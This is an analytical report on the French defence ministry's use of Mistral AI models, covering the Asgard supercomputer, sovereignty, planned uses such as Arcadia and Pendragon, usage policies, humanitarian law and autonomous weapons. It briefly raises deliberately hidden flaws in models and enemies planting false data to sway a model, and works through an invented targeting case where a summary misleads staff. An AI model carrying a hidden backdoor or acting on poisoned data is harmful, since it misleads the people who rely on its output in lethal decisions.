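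The ministry expected the supercomputer to be delivered in autumn 2025 and fully operational by the end of that year. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry dated 4 September in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports the launch, so the inauguration probably came some months before the machine was fully operational.

The type and number of Asgard's processors do not appear to be public. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* mentions only "a dense cluster of modern AI accelerators". It describes a classified network with no outside connection, separated groups of processors and detailed activity logs, which let cleared engineers train models on raw radar, sonar and video recordings. Without the processor count, outsiders cannot check the ministry's description of Asgard as Europe's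 most powerful classified supercomputer for AI, or estimate how large a model it could train.

No public document shows Asgard running or fine-tuning a Mistral model. The closest evidence is a press note, the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), which confirms that Asgard now trains models on the ministry's classified data but does not name them. Army Recognition illustrated its article on the Mistral AI contract with a photograph of Asgard and presented the contract and the machine as parts of one national plan. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on secret reports would be an obvious use of Asgard. The ministry can answer everyday office questions on Intradef, which avoids tying up a scarce training machine.

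### What the contract adds to free weights

Under Large 3's permissive licence, the ministry's own engineers could legally have done everything described so far without paying Mistral AI.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on digital dependence in May 2026. He said that customers who install the software on their own infrastructure pay for their own processors and storage, and that Mistral AI charges them for a licence and services (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

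The licence can cover proprietary models, which may be better than Large 3 at some tasks. Mistral AI warns that Large 3 can be outperformed by specialised reasoning models on strict reasoning and can lag behind models designed mainly for images. Both weaknesses matter to a ministry that plans operations and studies satellite pictures. Mistral AI also sells software for building and supervising agents, which would save AMIAD from writing its own.

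Services may be the more valuable part of the agreement, because the free licence comes with no support. Mistral AI cautions that Large 3 is hard to run efficiently at scale or with limited equipment, and its engineers have more experience running it than anyone else. They also know how they trained the model, which helps them adapt it.

The CEA renewed its agreement with Mistral even though it has run supercomputers for decades and could use the open-weight models on its own. This suggests that the company's help is worth paying for.

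### How sovereign is the arrangement?

In its press kit for the February 2025 summit, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces linked digital sovereignty to managing data storage, mastering models and owning computing capacity. By June 2026 it had a broader idea of sovereignty, which was full control of defence AI from design to use in operations. Running Mistral's models on state computers largely meets the first standard but falls well short of the second.

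A practical test is to imagine that a foreign government or supplier cut France off.

| Layer | The next day | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Still on the ministry's machines | No change |
| Weights | Installed copies keep running | Still usable if the licence allows it |
| Software | Installed programs keep running | France would have to maintain the open-source parts and replace some of the others |
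| Chips | Installed processors keep running | Hard to repair, replace or add to |
| Ownership of Mistral AI | No effect on installed copies | Shareholders could influence prices and priorities |
| Future versions | Not needed yet | Dependent on Mistral AI's own money and chips |

Mensch's main argument concerns this kind of interruption. He told the inquiry that a country using AI in essential services must make sure that nobody can cut off its access, above all in defence, where command centres already rely on it. If France had to import the technology, the exporter could refuse to supply it. Asked whether Europe could do without foreign suppliers, he said no. He sees sovereignty as bargaining power, because a country that makes and exports part of the technology can negotiate over the parts it buys.

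His colleague Audrey Herblin-Stoop added that a supplier under foreign control may have to hand over data under foreign law, such as the American Cloud Act, even if its servers are in Europe. This danger is very small for a model on a closed French network, whoever made the model.

That weakens the case for Mistral AI in particular. Open-weight models from American or Chinese developers would also run at Mont-Valérien without sending data abroad. A French supplier has other advantages. For example, its engineers can more easily get French security clearance, and French courts can enforce its contract. Mensch also argued that a model reflects its makers' choices, even in the kind of code it writes. The ministry can test for unwanted behaviour, but tests might miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

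France depends on American companies most for chips. An American company helped build Asgard, and Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 American H200 chips. France could replace the builder more easily than the chip designers. The French state now owns the supercomputer maker Bull (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*), but Bull's modernised factory in Angers makes AI servers with NVIDIA chips (Leroy, 2026, *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain*). The CEA announced that Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer that Bull is building, will combine a European central processor with AI accelerators from the American company AMD.

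The best reply is that losing the supply of chips would take effect more slowly than losing an online service. An American export ban would stop new deliveries, but the processors already at Mont-Valérien would keep working, probably for years, and the ministry could buy spares in advance. Mensch's bargaining argument also helps, since leading chipmakers need machines from ASML, Mistral AI's Dutch shareholder. But the Netherlands and the EU have more of that bargaining power than the French ministry does.

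Foreign investors are a smaller problem. Mensch testified that venture capital funds held less than 30% of the company, and that it had refused offers to buy it and aimed to list on the stock market. That figure predates the September 2026 funding round, and later shareholders don't have to follow his intentions. However, French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI.

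Large customers may influence Mistral AI as much as shareholders do. Microsoft has committed several billion dollars to using part of the company's European computing infrastructure, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Mensch estimated that all French public bodies together provided about 10% of the company's software revenue. The ministry might therefore not come first if Mistral AI had to choose between customers.

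Mistral AI's future models depend on foreign chips and on the company's success. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* reported that its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has 13,800 NVIDIA processors. An export ban could therefore delay the next generation of models even if the ministry's own machines kept running. The company also trails the leading American developers. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described it as clearly outdistanced, especially since the American company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

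Mensch replied that Mistral AI's models could find every software flaw publicly credited to Mythos. This is not very strong evidence, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. He was more persuasive when he said that France could not let Mythos scan its army's source code. For work that secret, the ministry has to compare Mistral's models with others it can run itself, and that excludes some of the strongest models.

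## What do the armed forces use Mistral's models for?

The most specific public list of uses is still the one in the summary of Thierry's interview with Alain Droniou of AMIAD: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and "piloter" (steering or managing) the Pendragon robotic unit. The summary is in the present tense, but it names no users and gives no stage of development, so the tools could be anything from prototypes to software in daily use. Outsiders have to infer from the tasks how the tools probably work.

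### Arms contracts

Much of an arms contract is standard text, and the DGA keeps a collection of model clauses for its buyers. A language model could find the clauses that fit a buyer's description of the need, fill in quantities and dates, and point out contradictions, such as a delivery date that differs between the contract and its annex. A buyer and a lawyer would then check the draft. The likely users are the DGA's buyers and AMIAD's small purchasing staff.

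Mistral AI's standard products already do this kind of office work for other customers, so it is probably the easiest of the three uses to put into service. The main danger is a clause that reads well but is wrong, which can bind the state for years. The ministry would also be wise not to let a Mistral model draft the specifications for a contract that Mistral AI hopes to win, such as the successor to the current agreement. Rivals could reasonably object, even if the company never saw the draft.

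### Naval missions

A naval staff ordered to patrol a strait for two weeks, for example, has to plan around the available ships, crews, fuel and ports, and the weather. A language model can read the orders, port notices and maintenance reports and draft a plan in the navy's usual format. It is less reliable at exact calculation, so a well-built tool uses ordinary software for that.

Suppose a frigate has to reach an area 1,800 nautical miles away. A route program assumes a speed of 15 knots and returns 120 hours. The model finds a maintenance report that limits the ship to 12 knots, runs the program again and gets 150 hours. It then warns the staff that the ship will arrive 30 hours later than first estimated. An officer might have missed the report, but the model might also misread it, so the warning should include a link to the original.

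Security approval for such a sensitive tool would probably take a long time, so a trial is somewhat more likely than regular service. No official has confirmed either.

### Pendragon

AMIAD has been involved in Pendragon since the project began in 2025. Its task is to develop command and control for a unit made up entirely of drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, which summarises a report by GICAT, the trade association of French land-defence companies. Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to learn what is happening and give orders.

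"Piloter" therefore probably means helping to direct the unit, not flying each drone. If a commander ordered the unit to watch two bridges until nightfall, the model would assign drones to each bridge and schedule their replacements, while other programs would do the flying. Theatrum Belli lists several other systems that a drone unit needs, including ones for navigating without satellite signals, locating enemy transmitters, and recognising objects in camera images. Safran.AI and Thales already sell some of these. The main remaining difficulty is making the systems work together, and a language model could help by translating a plain order into instructions for each one.

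The evidence for Mistral AI's role in Pendragon is weaker than for the other two uses. The introduction to Thierry's interview lists Pendragon, Arcadia and the partnership with Mistral as separate projects, and only the shorter summary describes Pendragon as part of the partnership. But the March 2025 memorandum included robotics as a research theme, so Mistral AI's contribution may still be research.

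### Arcadia

Mistral AI is one of several companies working on Arcadia, the French forces' planned command-and-control software. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, named Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the partners (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Arcadia builds on Artemis, the ministry's project for processing large amounts of defence data, which started in 2022. The forces want Arcadia as an alternative to the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data with AI analysis to help commanders identify targets and decide faster. NATO staff began training on Maven in August 2025.

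Justel described the design in more detail in the full article, which Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, republished as *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*. Each command post would connect to servers in the field, linked in a mesh so that data could take several routes between them. If an enemy destroyed one post or cut its link, the others would keep their data and carry on, which makes the system harder to disable than one that relies on a single distant cloud. The army already has some of these data hubs and is buying more.

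A post that loses its connection has to rely on its own server, so Arcadia may need small models in the field and a large one at headquarters.

The army also wants an open system that any manufacturer can plug its products into. Justel said the forces did not want to return to the old arrangement, in which one manufacturer received the whole system and owned all the data. An open system, like the open architectures that the DGA wants to require, makes it easier to bring Mistral AI in and to replace it.

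Mistral AI's exact role in Arcadia is not public. Since Safran.AI specialises in analysing images, Mistral probably works on text, for example by letting officers search reports by asking questions in everyday language.

#### How far the programme has got

The army tested Arcadia in the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. It then planned to take Arcadia to CWIX, a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, in which allies check whether their systems can exchange data. Justel said Arcadia was designed to meet NATO's standards for connecting national networks and that Maven had not integrated those standards. Palantir replied that Maven complied with their principles and that it was working towards certification. The CWIX results would help check Justel's claim about Arcadia, but the army does not appear to have published any.

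According to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, the ministry presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September, and it will not enter service before the end of 2027. The main contracts were still open a week later. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) described a programme worth billions of euros, for which Thales faced strong competition from the Danish software company Systematic and the French data company ChapsVision. Mistral AI has helped develop Arcadia, but that does not guarantee it a place in the finished system.

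#### Why the EU did not fund it

France applied unsuccessfully for European funding for Arcadia. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported on 14 October that the shortlisted projects each involved about ten manufacturers from several countries, whereas Arcadia had been "deemed too typically French". The known partners fit that description, since three of the four companies that Justel named, Mistral AI, Safran and Thales, are French, and the fourth, Airbus, is a more European group.

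The decision exposed a conflict between two of France's aims. France wants a system that no foreign power can withhold, and the simplest way to get one is to use French companies. But EU defence funding is partly meant to make companies from different member states work together. Justel had said in June that several European countries were interested in Arcadia, but interest from possible buyers did not add a manufacturer to the bid.

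The refusal may not be final. La Lettre's French version of the story, *IA militaire* (2026), also includes the qualification "pour l'instant" (for now). France could apply again with foreign partners, and a contract for Systematic would give it one. Meanwhile, France has to fund the programme itself or find other partners, which matters more for a system costing billions than for a software licence. The forces have continued to promote Arcadia. A week after the news from Brussels, Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) quoted the chief of the defence staff, who argued that mastery of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could rely on neither China nor the United States for it.

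#### Is Arcadia part of the framework agreement?

No public source links Arcadia to the framework agreement with Mistral AI. Ruitenberg names the company as a partner but mentions no contract, and La Lettre does not link Arcadia to the agreement in its reports on the competition and the funding bid.

Mistral's models could reach Arcadia in two ways. The ministry could order them under the framework agreement and, if the licence allows, supply them to whichever company builds the system. Or that company could hire Mistral AI as a subcontractor, without using the agreement. The first way suits the open design better, because the ministry would keep control of the model and could change it later.

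The dates are a problem for the first option because the framework agreement will have only about a year left if Arcadia enters service at the end of 2027. A command system usually stays in service for many years, so the ministry would need a lasting right to use the models or a new contract soon afterwards.

### Maïa at the atomic energy commission

Of all the uses of Mistral's models by organisations that can use the framework agreement, Maïa is the best documented, although most of its users are probably civilian researchers. When the CEA renewed its agreement with Mistral AI in June 2026, it described Maïa as an experimental platform for its 22,000 staff and said they had helped develop it.

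"Experimental" probably means that the CEA is still changing Maïa and does not yet promise the reliability of a finished service. The 22,000 figure is the size of the workforce, and the number who use Maïa could be much smaller. Staff can use it only for unclassified work, so it is not evidence that Mistral's models help to design nuclear warheads.

The renewal is probably a separate contract, because the CEA and Mistral had already worked together for more than two years, since before the memorandum, and the CEA presented the renewal as an agreement between the two of them. It could also be an order under the ministry's framework agreement, which the CEA is allowed to use and which was notified six months before the renewal. The CEA may have moved an old arrangement onto the ministry's terms, perhaps to get a better price, but it would then be expected to mention the ministry or AMIAD.

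An award notice in the CEA's name would be good evidence of a separate contract, but the absence of one would prove little.

### Tools with no confirmed link to Mistral

The ministry runs at least two other language tools that readers could mistake for Mistral products. One is Berthier, a language model that the army developed for staff officers and named after Napoleon's chief of staff. In the article that UNDEF republished, Justel said that officers use it to summarise information, retrieve operational data and help draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. This is the clearest public description of how a French army headquarters uses a language model, but Justel did not say how many officers use it.

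The army may have built Berthier by fine-tuning an open-weight model. It has not named a source for any such model, though Mistral AI would be an obvious one.

The second tool is GenIAl.intradef, the ministry's assistant for everyday work. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, it can answer questions, help with writing, summarise and translate documents, transcribe speech, and extract text from images. The ministry tested it for several months, then began gradually opening it to all staff in December 2024. The ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025) adds that AMIAD produced a version of the chatbot's model that handles the ministry's vocabulary better. Neither account names the original model.

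GenIAl.intradef was in service a year before the framework agreement, so its first model cannot have been ordered under that agreement. The ministry could since have replaced that model with one from Mistral. An outside user would notice little difference, because the screen and functions could stay the same.

### Which uses belong to the contract?

No specific use is publicly documented as an order under the framework agreement.

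| Group | Use | Users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented under the agreement | None | None named | Not applicable |
| Documented, but contractual basis unclear | Drafting arms contracts | Probably buyers at the DGA and AMIAD | Unknown |
| | Planning naval missions | Probably naval staffs | Unknown |
| | Pendragon | AMIAD and probably the army | In development |
| | Arcadia | Command posts and headquarters | Tested in exercises; in service at the end of 2027 at the earliest |
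| | Maïa | CEA staff | Experimental platform for 22,000 people |
| Suggested only by commentators | Captured documents, technical manuals, lessons learned, briefings, maintenance records, scanned reports | None known | None known |
| | Logistics, intelligence analysis, simulation | None known | None known |
| | Hydrographic, aerospace and scientific data | Possibly SHOM, ONERA and the CEA | None known |

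The first three uses in the middle group could arguably go in the first group, because the framework agreement is the only known contract between the ministry and Mistral AI. That is a reasonable guess for contract drafting, which needs finished software and support, but a weaker one for Pendragon, which could still fall under the research part of the memorandum.

The commentators' suggestions come mainly from Army Recognition and TechRepublic. Some describe work that the ministry's staff can already do with AI. For instance, GenIAl.intradef translates documents and reads scanned pages. An officer may well be translating a manual with a language model today, but that would not make the translation a use of the agreement with Mistral.

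### Is there evidence that the tools help?

The ministry and Mistral AI have not published the number of active users, the time saved or the error rate for any of these uses. The CEA has given only the size of its workforce. The army's exercises show that Arcadia can run outside a laboratory, but no published results show whether it led to better or faster decisions.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces expects GenIAl.intradef to save time. In its announcement, Olivier Aguillon, who heads an AI unit at the armed forces staff, said the aim was to spend that time on the parts of staff work that need more thought. He gave no measurement of the time saved.

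Civilian officials have published a little more. numerique.gouv.fr's *L'Assistant IA* reports that 10,000 users of the civil service's assistant sent more than half a million messages and uploaded more than 150,000 documents in six months, which it calls a strong impact. The average is about 50 messages per person, or roughly two a week, which is fairly light use. A few enthusiasts may have sent most of them. The figures do not show whether the answers were right or whether anyone finished work sooner.

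A sound evaluation would compare the same task done with and without the model, and count the time people spend checking and correcting its output. It would also record how serious each error is, because a clumsy sentence matters much less than a missing secrecy clause.

Suppose the DGA wants to test a tool for drafting maintenance contracts. Forty buyers each draft two contracts of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, in random order. Lawyers then check the drafts for serious errors without knowing which ones were written with the model. The results below are invented.

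| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Checking | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Drafts with a serious error | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Average time for repairs, at 8 hours per faulty draft | 0.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Total per contract | 12.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

The overall saving is 3.4 hours per contract, or about 27%, compared with 60% if only drafting time is counted. With so few drafts, the difference in errors could easily be due to chance. The DGA would need more than 300 drafts of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference of that size. This would be worth the effort, because an error found only when a supplier goes to court costs far more than eight hours of staff time. The ministry could publish such totals without revealing the contents of any contract.

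## What limits apply to military use of the models?

No published term of the framework agreement restricts the use of Mistral AI's models in weapons, targeting or surveillance. The contract may still contain such a restriction, because the ministry and the company have not published most of its terms.

The technology news site Trending Topics reported that Mistral AI declined to say whether its defence deals exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the refusal, but Arthur Mensch came close to answering the question on 28 May 2026. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP (*Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence*, 2026). He also guaranteed "total sovereignty over weapons operation". AFP added that customers could build Mistral's smaller models into drones and other weapons.

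Given this attitude, Mistral is unlikely to have demanded that its own government agree to a ban on using the models for weapons. It also has a commercial reason not to, since defence brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue, according to AFP. The ministry could have written its own limits into the contract, but it has more direct ways to control its staff.

### Mistral AI's own rules

The company's public rules seem to contradict Mensch. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect 18 days before the notification, forbids users to generate content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development, military and warfare". Read literally, this might stop an officer from asking the online chatbot to shorten a training timetable. But the clause appears in a list of illegal activities, so the company may have meant a narrower ban.

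The clause is probably still in force. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists three changes in June 2026: a product name, how to report violations, and the wording on how quickly the company investigates. In September ConductAtlas found no change to the policy's scope or substance.

Mistral's policy does not apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to the company's open-source models. The ban therefore applies when an officer uses the company's website, but not when an officer uses the same model on the ministry's network.

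Mistral AI (2026) has separate standard terms for customers who run its products on their own computers. These contain no military clause, but they require customers to report any leak of a model's weights at once and allow the company to audit a customer's premises and computer systems once a year. The ministry would hardly accept such an audit at a classified site, so it probably negotiated different terms. This version also dates from March 2026, three months after the notification.

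Under one odd exception in the standard terms, customers who use products that generate speech must follow the usage policy even on their own machines. The exception is evidently meant mainly to prevent fraud with cloned voices, but on a strict reading it would also bring back the ban on military content. An army that wanted a Mistral model to read out warnings to a vehicle crew would need to settle this point in its contract.

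ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes the model card for a newer model, Mistral Medium 3.5, as prohibiting "use in the development of weapons". The card, a technical description published with the model, also refers to Mistral's general terms for both online use and downloaded copies of the weights. This is hard to reconcile with a usage policy that exempts open models. The weights are released under a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The ordinary MIT licence allows any use, so a binding ban would have to come from the modifications or from the general terms. Even then, a ban on developing weapons would not obviously cover planning a patrol or choosing a target.

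| How the forces use the model | Does a published Mistral AI rule restrict military use? |
|---|---|
| Through the company's website or servers | Yes, under the usage policy |
| On the ministry's own computers, under the contract | Not under the usage policy; the contract's terms are secret |
| As free weights, Mistral Large 3 | No; its permissive licence has no military exclusion |
| As free weights, Mistral Medium 3.5 | Unclear; the model card prohibits weapons development |
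| As a speech product on a customer's computers, under standard terms | Apparently yes, because those terms bring in the usage policy |

Mistral AI would also struggle to enforce a ban if the forces ran its models on a closed network. The usage policy's main penalty is to suspend or close an account, which does not affect a customer who already has the model's files. The company cannot see what officers type on such a network, and it has no general right to end a French public contract. In practice, the state therefore has to set the limits on how the forces use the models.

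### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law applies to an attack whatever software the staff used to prepare it. Three of its principles matter most here:

- **Distinction:** forces may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
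- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to check the target and to reduce civilian harm.

All three call for judgement about a particular situation. A language model can find a report of civilians in a building, but a commander still has to decide whether the military advantage justifies the danger to them.

Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds France, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must also determine, before putting it into service, whether international law would forbid its use. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson discuss the legal and technical difficulties of such reviews in *Guerre et nouvelles technologies*, an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

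A drone that picks its own targets clearly needs a review. A program that summarises reports is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it might count as part of a method of warfare if staff rely on it to select targets. France has not said publicly how it would classify such a program. The classification could also change, since a tool approved for office work can later be used in an operations room without any change to its code.

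AMIAD has a unit called SANGRIA that evaluates algorithms intended for defence systems, according to *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* by senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026). The unit treats an AI model as one component of a larger system, and also examines how people supervise that system and take back control. Under this approach, a summariser used in both the pay office and a targeting cell would need a separate assessment for each. Thierry's interview with Alain Droniou of AMIAD also describes a tension between using AI in operations and respecting humanitarian law, which the agency has to manage.

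*Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from the French business school EGE, notes that the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. The Act therefore does not limit how the armed forces use the models.

### The French position on autonomous weapons

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, which French officials call SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*). Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that the Terminator would not march on 14 July. The ministry's defence ethics committee refined the position in 2021.

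France defines a SALA as a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without human supervision and outside any chain of command. It could also change its own behaviour or goals beyond its original programming. France considers such weapons incompatible with humanitarian law because nobody could guarantee that they would respect its principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

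France accepts a second category, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions (SALIA, *systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*). Commanders remain responsible for these weapons and set the mission's goals, the rules of engagement, the area and duration of the action, and the conditions in which the weapons may act.

| Arrangement | Who decides on each strike? | French position |
|---|---|---|
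| Human "in the loop" | A person authorises each use of force | Accepted |
| Human "on the loop" | The system, within limits set by a person who supervises it and can stop it | Accepted, as SALIA |
| Fully autonomous lethal weapon | The system, with no supervision or chain of command | Rejected, as SALA |

France asks for "appropriate" human control, which it considers more practical than the "meaningful" human control often discussed in international talks. Neither term specifies how much time or information the person exercising control needs.

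The French definition of a SALA is very narrow. Hardly any army would want a weapon outside any commander's control, so France gives up little by rejecting it. The difficult cases are all among the SALIA, which France accepts. For example, Le Gleut and colleagues cite "fire and forget" missiles as proof that SALIA already exist. But a person "on the loop" is supposed to be able to interrupt the system, and by their own account nobody can redirect such a missile after launch, so a person controls it only until it is fired.

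The same limit will be at issue with the Pendragon robotic unit. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), published by the research institute Ifri, describes the unit's robots and drones as able to carry out missions in full autonomy. French doctrine could still allow this if a commander sets the mission and its limits.

#### Pressure to loosen the doctrine

The three senators want France to go further and accept increasingly autonomous systems for defence, without adding many new rules or ruling out any field of research. They argue that attacks by large numbers of fast drones may leave people too little time to react, and that France would fall behind technologically if its rules were stricter than its competitors'. They still want the state to regulate how the forces use the results of that research. Their report is advice from a parliamentary committee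 and does not change government policy.

The senators' case is partly persuasive. A ship under attack by forty drones cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot, and a mistake that destroys an unmanned drone kills nobody. The senators conclude that lethality loses its meaning when machines fight machines, but that holds only if the system can reliably tell an unmanned drone from a crewed helicopter and the wreckage does not fall on people.

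Critics think the safeguards are already weakening. La Grande Conversation's *Tuer sans décider* (2026) argues that human approval of strikes is becoming "more formal and less real" each year, because an army that waits for a person to confirm every shot loses to one that does not. The essay attributes this change more to competition between armies than to cynical leaders. The senators largely agree with the essay about the pressure to act quickly, but draw opposite conclusions.

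No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The UN held a conference on regulating them from 16 to 20 November 2026. *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026), a Numerama article on that meeting, points out that autonomy is already present at every stage from observation to the strike. Doctrines that focus on the final shot can miss the earlier stages, where a language model is more likely to be used.

### A summary used to choose a target

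The following case is invented. No public evidence shows that the French forces use a Mistral model to choose targets.

Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether a warehouse is an enemy ammunition depot. A search program finds twelve reports, and a language model condenses them into half a page. Four of the reports matter:

- **3 May:** an informant has seen lorries deliver ammunition to the warehouse.
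- **5 May:** an allied service reports the same deliveries, on the word of the same informant.
- **9 May:** an analyst's weekly note repeats the allied report.
- **20 May:** a drone crew sees families carrying bedding into the warehouse.

Suppose a model produces this text: "Three sources confirm that the warehouse holds ammunition. Civilians have been seen nearby." Both sentences are clear and plausible but wrong, because a single source was counted three times and the civilians are inside the building.

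People exercise judgement at several points. An intelligence analyst checks the summary and opens the links to the first three reports. All three mention ammunition, so the claim seems sound unless she also checks the source of each report's information. A targeting officer then estimates the danger to civilians. Because of the word "nearby", he counts people in the street and misses perhaps sixty in the warehouse. A legal adviser uses his estimate to assess proportionality, and the commander approves the strike.

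A person has authorised this use of force, so the arrangement meets the French standard for keeping a human in the loop. The distinction between SALA and SALIA does not address this error, because the error happened well before anyone fired and the weapon may be an ordinary guided bomb with no AI in it.

The number of people who approve a strike matters less than whether they check independently. Suppose that the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander each read the original reports, and that each catches 70% of such errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is:

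0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 27 errors in 1,000

Now suppose that only the analyst opens the reports. The other two see a well-written summary and catch just 10% of its errors:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, or 243 errors in 1,000

The same three people now let through nine times as many errors. Time pressure makes this more likely, because reading twelve reports might take forty minutes, while the summary takes one.

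A decision-support system can make errors when it draws on incorrect, incomplete or outdated databases. To illustrate this risk, Le Gleut and colleagues cite the bombing of a school in Minab during the American strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, which several sources attributed to targeting errors by Palantir's Maven system. The senators do not prejudge who was responsible. They also warn of "hallucinations", in which a model invents information, and of enemies who plant false data to influence a model's behaviour.

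People make these mistakes without AI too. A tired analyst could easily have counted the informant three times. Harper (2025), in *L'IA va-t-elle transformer la manière dont les conflits armés sont déclenchés, menés* on the Red Cross's blog, writes that supporters of military AI point to human error and expect more precise targeting to reduce civilian suffering. Opponents reply that decisions made with AI may be just as bad or worse, and that its margins of error create disproportionate risks. Harper adds that machines may be unable to reproduce every aspect of human judgement, and that people may not want them to.

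In the warehouse case, a better-designed tool would help more than a general answer to that debate. It could group reports by their original source, show the date and exact words behind each claim, and put signs of civilians at the top. The legal adviser could receive the original reports before seeing the summary. The headquarters could add known errors to practice summaries and measure how many its staff catch. These measures would take time, though still less than working without the model.

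If the strike killed the families, nobody could prosecute the model. According to EGE's report, a robot has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the state, the soldier, the manufacturer or whoever certified the system. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Investigators would need a record of the model's version, the reports it received and the text it produced to tell whether the fault lay with the software, the data or the staff.

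### Who should set the limits?

Unlike Mistral AI, Anthropic tried to bar the American government from using its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute turned into a legal fight with the Pentagon. By late May 2026, tensions had eased somewhat, according to AFP.

On paper, Mistral AI's ban on military content in its online services is much broader than Anthropic's two limits. But Anthropic wanted its limits to apply to the government itself, while Mistral AI's policy exempts any customer that runs the models on its own machines, as the French ministry presumably does for its most secret work.

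Mensch argues for leaving the decision to governments because a defence ministry has considerably more legitimacy than a company that supplies one technology, and because soldiers know their job and its dangers. He also argues, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*, that Europe should have its own military AI tools because its adversaries already use them.

France has a further reason to agree with him. A supplier's veto would bring back some of the dependence that France chose a French company to avoid, even if the company meant well. A company can also change its rules when its owners or finances change, and voters have no say in that.

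One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that the developer has tested the model and may know better than a general how often it invents sources. Contractual limits are also useful where the law is vague or slow to change, or where a later government might abuse a tool that the present one uses responsibly. They can respect the consciences of the people who build the technology, too. Staff at Google DeepMind, for example, have protested against the sale of the company's technology to Israeli and American forces.

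Mensch accepts part of this, saying that the company is responsible for choosing its customers. That choice does limit military use, but it comes before the sale and does nothing about later misuse. His argument from legitimacy also depends on the customer. Mistral AI has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg as well as France. A government that answers to a free parliament and independent courts has a much stronger claim to decide for itself than one that does not.

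Elected governments deserve the final say because voters, deputies and judges can hold them to account. Even in France, this argument is weaker than it could be, because deputies cannot easily question limits they have never seen. The ministry could publish its rules on using language models in targeting without revealing any targets or the price of the contract.

It would probably be better to divide the work between the state and Mistral AI. The state should decide which military uses are acceptable, since it bears the legal responsibility for them. Mistral AI should tell the ministry in writing what it has tested each model for and where the model fails, and should be free to refuse support for a use it considers unsafe. Mensch already says that guardrails against "unreasonable actions" are fundamentally important to clients. For the warehouse, Mistral AI would tell the headquarters how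 often the model treats repeated reports as independent, before anyone relies on the model's summaries to choose a target.
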